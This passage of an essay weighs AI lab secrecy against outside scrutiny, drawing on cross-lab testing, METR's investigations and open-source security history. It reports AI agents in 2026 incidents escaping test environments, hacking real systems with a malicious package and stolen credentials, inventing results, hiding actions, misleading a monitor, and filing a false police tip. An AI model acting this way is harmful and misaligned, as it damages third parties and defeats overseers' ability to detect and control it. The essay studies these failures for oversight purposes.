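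Tyler's side can point out that Szilard's first campaign for secrecy failed as soon as one group refused to join it. The basic discovery was already public, so physicists in several countries could see what to look for next. Later, the lack of publications revealed the American project. The critic's side can point to graphite, a practical detail that stayed secret after everyone knew the general idea and that may have kept a rival on a worse approach for years. A lab today that hides its training details after rivals have seen its product is trying to do what Szilard did with graphite.

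AI labs are in a weaker position to keep such a secret. A frontier lab makes money by letting outsiders query its models, while the wartime project had nothing to sell. Rivals can also lure AI researchers away with higher salaries, whereas most wartime physicists had no such offer from Germany and withheld results because they feared it. A rival today can also correct a mistake like Bothe's more quickly, because it can test many methods on a small model within days, although the benefits of some methods appear only in a large and expensive run.

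Silence is probably less revealing now. Flerov could draw his conclusion because researchers in a busy field had all stopped publishing at once, whereas frontier labs withhold so much for commercial reasons that one more missing paper means little. A lab would reveal more if it published freely and then stopped on a single subject. Google DeepMind's embargo covers a whole class of strategic papers, so a rival who notices the gap learns much less about where to look.

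## Do outsiders find dangers that developers miss?

A lab that hides its research from rivals also hides it from people who might find a fault in it. Bostrom gave two reasons why such secrecy could harm safety research more than capability research.

Outsiders may find dangers that developers miss partly because developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about capability. If a model is bad at programming, its programs fail and everyone notices, but a model that would behave dangerously in some rare situation may pass every test until that situation arises. Staff who hope their model is safe therefore see less evidence against that belief, and colleagues who share the hope reinforce it. Outsiders may be less inclined to assume that the model is safe.

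Bostrom's other reason is that everyone benefits from safety, whoever pays for it. A lab's staff have private reasons to make its systems more capable, so outsiders and their funders are more likely to work on safety.

He also gave the obvious reply that outsiders who cannot see a system cannot make it more capable either. Suppose a lab has 90 capability researchers and 10 safety researchers, and openness attracts 30 outside helpers. If the helpers divide their work as the lab does, both kinds of research grow by 30% and the balance stays the same. If half of them choose safety, safety research grows by 150% and capability research by 17%. But rivals can also use the extra capability research.

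The number of outsiders may matter less than how differently they think from the developer's staff. Suppose staff catch 80% of a model's dangerous faults and outsiders have a 50% chance of catching any given fault. If the two groups make unrelated mistakes, outsiders reduce the share of faults that remain from 20% to 10%. But they may find nothing new if they share the staff's assumptions and overlook the same things.

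### Two labs test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which it thought were representative of what people used most, and ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each lab used the other's models through the ordinary developer interface, and each switched off some external safety filters that would have interfered with the tests.

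Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while o3 and o4-mini answered more of them and made more mistakes.

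The exercise found real weaknesses, but it is unclear how many the developers already knew about. OpenAI, for instance, had withdrawn a sycophantic version of GPT-4o that April. Felstead recommended joint testing partly because it avoids blind spots peculiar to one lab. This is plausible, since each lab designs its tests around the failures it has already thought of. A competitor also has the skill to find faults and little reason to overlook them, although it is not the disinterested outsider Bostrom had in mind.

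The testers could see how the models behaved but not how the other lab had trained them. Anthropic also left out OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, o3-pro, because it did not work with the interface that Anthropic's tools best supported.

Outside testing of public models also starts late. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before telling the public about it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*.

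### What METR could ask

METR avoided this delay in its Frontier Risk Report by examining four companies' internal models. It documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents escaped from test environments, some invented results, and some tried to hide what they had done.

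Cotra, who ran the project, described its limits in Planned Obsolescence. Every question in METR's questionnaire to the companies needed an obvious connection to the risk of misaligned AI. METR could ask whether any model reasoned in neuralese, reasoning that people cannot read, and all four companies said no. It could not ask a company to describe its training in detail, although the answer might have suggested better questions. A friend of Cotra's compared this to inspecting a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

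Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers before METR received them. The companies could also redact whatever they had shared, so for months only a small group at METR could discuss all the evidence. In a related exercise, one METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses and could not tell even his manager how it was going.

Cotra said that once the redactions were settled and METR could talk to more people, those people raised many new considerations and ways of looking at the problem. Cotra saw the discussion before and after, so this is direct testimony that additional critics help. However, Cotra did not say what the new points were or whether any revealed a danger the companies had missed. The people who raised them were also METR's peers, so a larger circle of experts might have been enough without full publication.

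In its next investigation, METR had deeper access to a single company, Anthropic. It studied internal data and interviewed staff from mid-August to late October 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the research. Its range for the increase was roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump with Mythos.

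Anthropic had already noticed this. Six weeks earlier it had published its own estimate of a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Outsiders had underestimated the change, including METR's team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR's work gave the public a reason to believe the finding without relying on the company's word.

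But the public could not check all of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, along with its analysis of what might slow progress. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Bostrom's reply applies here, because the details that would help critics judge the danger could also help a rival add to it.

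Anthropic has given six METR researchers work laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The company cannot block what they publish. It can ask them to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may publicly say what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that conducts narrower reviews, needs Anthropic's permission to publish its results.

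### How Anthropic found its own incidents

The hacking incidents of 2026 are a more direct test, because the record shows who noticed each one and when. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach in July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test sessions in which Claude could have reached the internet, and that Anthropic found three incidents of its own. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, but the earliest incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in its records for about three months.

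Even then, Anthropic's search missed a fourth incident, from January. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic came across a set that the search had overlooked, which led it to the incident. Anthropic made the discovery itself, but it did so because it was preparing for an outside investigator.

Outsiders also contributed to the problem. One outside partner had built all four tests, and a configuration error left Claude connected to the internet when it had been told it was not. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

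Anthropic's first explanation is some evidence for Bostrom's point about self-deception. In July, the company said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. The company then reran parts of the Mythos 5 session with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model kept attacking until the signs were unambiguous. By September, Anthropic had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue, and that the model had been reckless.

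The July explanation was the more comfortable one for Anthropic, but the company corrected it through its own analysis while METR's independent investigation was still to come. Insiders can therefore overcome this kind of bias if they look hard enough. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. One of its newer monitoring systems would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

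Outside testers noticed similar behaviour. Britain's AI Security Institute separately reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

### The false police tip

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed more incidents, which the company considered much less severe. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on paid data, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on one of its tools.

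In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a web form to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reported that on 18 July the model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages when it reached a page about the murder. It wrote the tip as if it were someone who remembered seeing a person matching the suspect's description. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Claude's instructions ruled out logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention forms.

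Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Anthropic published its report two days after that. The police called the delay unacceptable. They had held the tip all along, but their website had marked it as spam, and only Anthropic's records could show that an AI system had written it.

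Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have. These precautions are sensible, but they prevent readers from checking the company's judgement that the incidents did little harm. The Philadelphia case is an exception because the city's police published their own account.

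### Finding agents from their public traces

Some outsiders found incidents without access to a developer's lab. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), some of them from the AI oversight lab Transluce, searched records from a Portuguese web archive and a web security service, both of which AI agents appeared to have used to reach other sites. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* reports failed attempts to hack the US Department of Education's civil rights data site and Canada's national library and archives. Agents also probed other government websites aggressively, but the records showed no sign that any had obtained private information.

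OpenAI confirmed related incidents involving the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It was still investigating the one at the Education Department when the news broke, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. The Education Department case is probably the clearest in which outsiders documented something before the developer could explain it. But OpenAI was conducting its own review at the time, and outsiders needed the company to confirm which agents were its own.

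This method finds only agents that leave traces in public records. On 18 June an OpenAI model reached nonpublic files in an Australian government service that publishes health statistics. OpenAI told the agency on 10 September, 84 days later, as Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports. Altman acknowledged that the company had not disclosed some incidents as quickly as it would have liked, and said it was dealing with the most serious first.

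### Does public code have fewer hidden flaws?

Supporters of openness often compare AI research to open-source software, where, as the programmer Eric Raymond wrote, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." If that holds for AI, labs that publish their methods should learn of dangerous flaws sooner.

Software provides only limited evidence that openness improves security. In a 2002 paper on the security of open and closed systems, the computer scientist Ross Anderson showed that, under idealised assumptions, publishing code helps attackers and defenders equally because it makes flaws easier for both to find. Openness improves security only if something favours the defenders, for example if they search harder or repair flaws faster.

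In 2009, Guido Schryen compared the published vulnerabilities of eight open-source and nine closed-source packages. In half of the comparisons, people disclosed flaws more often in the open package, and in the rest he found no difference. The flaws did not differ significantly in severity. More frequent disclosures may mean that more people were looking or that there were more flaws to find.

Flaws in public code can survive for years. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers are known for checking their code carefully. In their 2006 paper, 62% of the reported vulnerabilities had existed since the start of the period, and these had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the widely used open-source encryption library OpenSSL, went unreported for about two years until two teams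 found it independently in 2014.

Public code sometimes helps outsiders find dangers that developers miss. In 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a test machine took half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to a back door that someone had hidden in XZ Utils, an open-source compression tool. Most users had not yet installed the affected version. Freund found the back door because he could examine the software himself, though he was trying to explain a slow login, not auditing the code.

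The comparison becomes less useful for a trained model. A programmer can often find and correct the faulty line in a program, but nobody writes a model's weights line by line, and the training code does not reveal how the model will behave in every situation. Anthropic had the training data and records for Mythos 5, yet it could not identify a single root cause of the model's biased reasoning. Outsiders who could read only the published method would have had even less information.

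Attackers can also exploit a flaw in OpenSSL only until users install the repair, whereas rivals can go on using a published training method.

### Which findings needed publication

| Finding | Who found it | Evidence they used | What was already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with harmful requests | Anthropic | Access to the models with fewer filters | The models |
| Claude broke into real systems | Anthropic | Its own transcripts | OpenAI's account of a similar breach |
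| Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed | METR | Internal data and interviews | Some of Anthropic's own estimates |
| Claude sent a false police tip | Anthropic | Its own records | Nothing that identified Claude |
| Agents tried to hack a US government site | Cable and colleagues | Public web records | Traces the agents had left |

None of these findings depended on a lab publishing its training methods. That is only weak evidence against publishing them, because leading labs publish so few that outsiders have had little chance to find faults that way. Several companies have admitted that they accidentally trained on their models' chains of thought, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning. If their research had been fully transparent, outsiders might have noticed the mistake while it was happening.

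An investigator inside the company could also have noticed this without revealing the method to rivals. METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, because it considers this necessary for tracing the causes of misbehaviour. This requires much more access than an ordinary customer has, but not public release.

Public release is more valuable for accounts of what went wrong. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and other labs could do the same. A private warning might have prompted Anthropic's search too, but it would not have reached independent researchers or the organisations whose systems were at risk. Anthropic has published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others can check its interpretation. Such a transcript reveals far more about how a model fails than about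 how to train a stronger one.

The volume of records may limit what any investigator can find. After discovering the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million, far more than people could read, so Anthropic used Claude to review them. The search found no other incidents as severe. But a model's reasoning had already misled one of Anthropic's monitors, and Claude might overlook the same kinds of misbehaviour in other Claude models. An outside investigator could reduce that risk by having another developer's model review the records as well.
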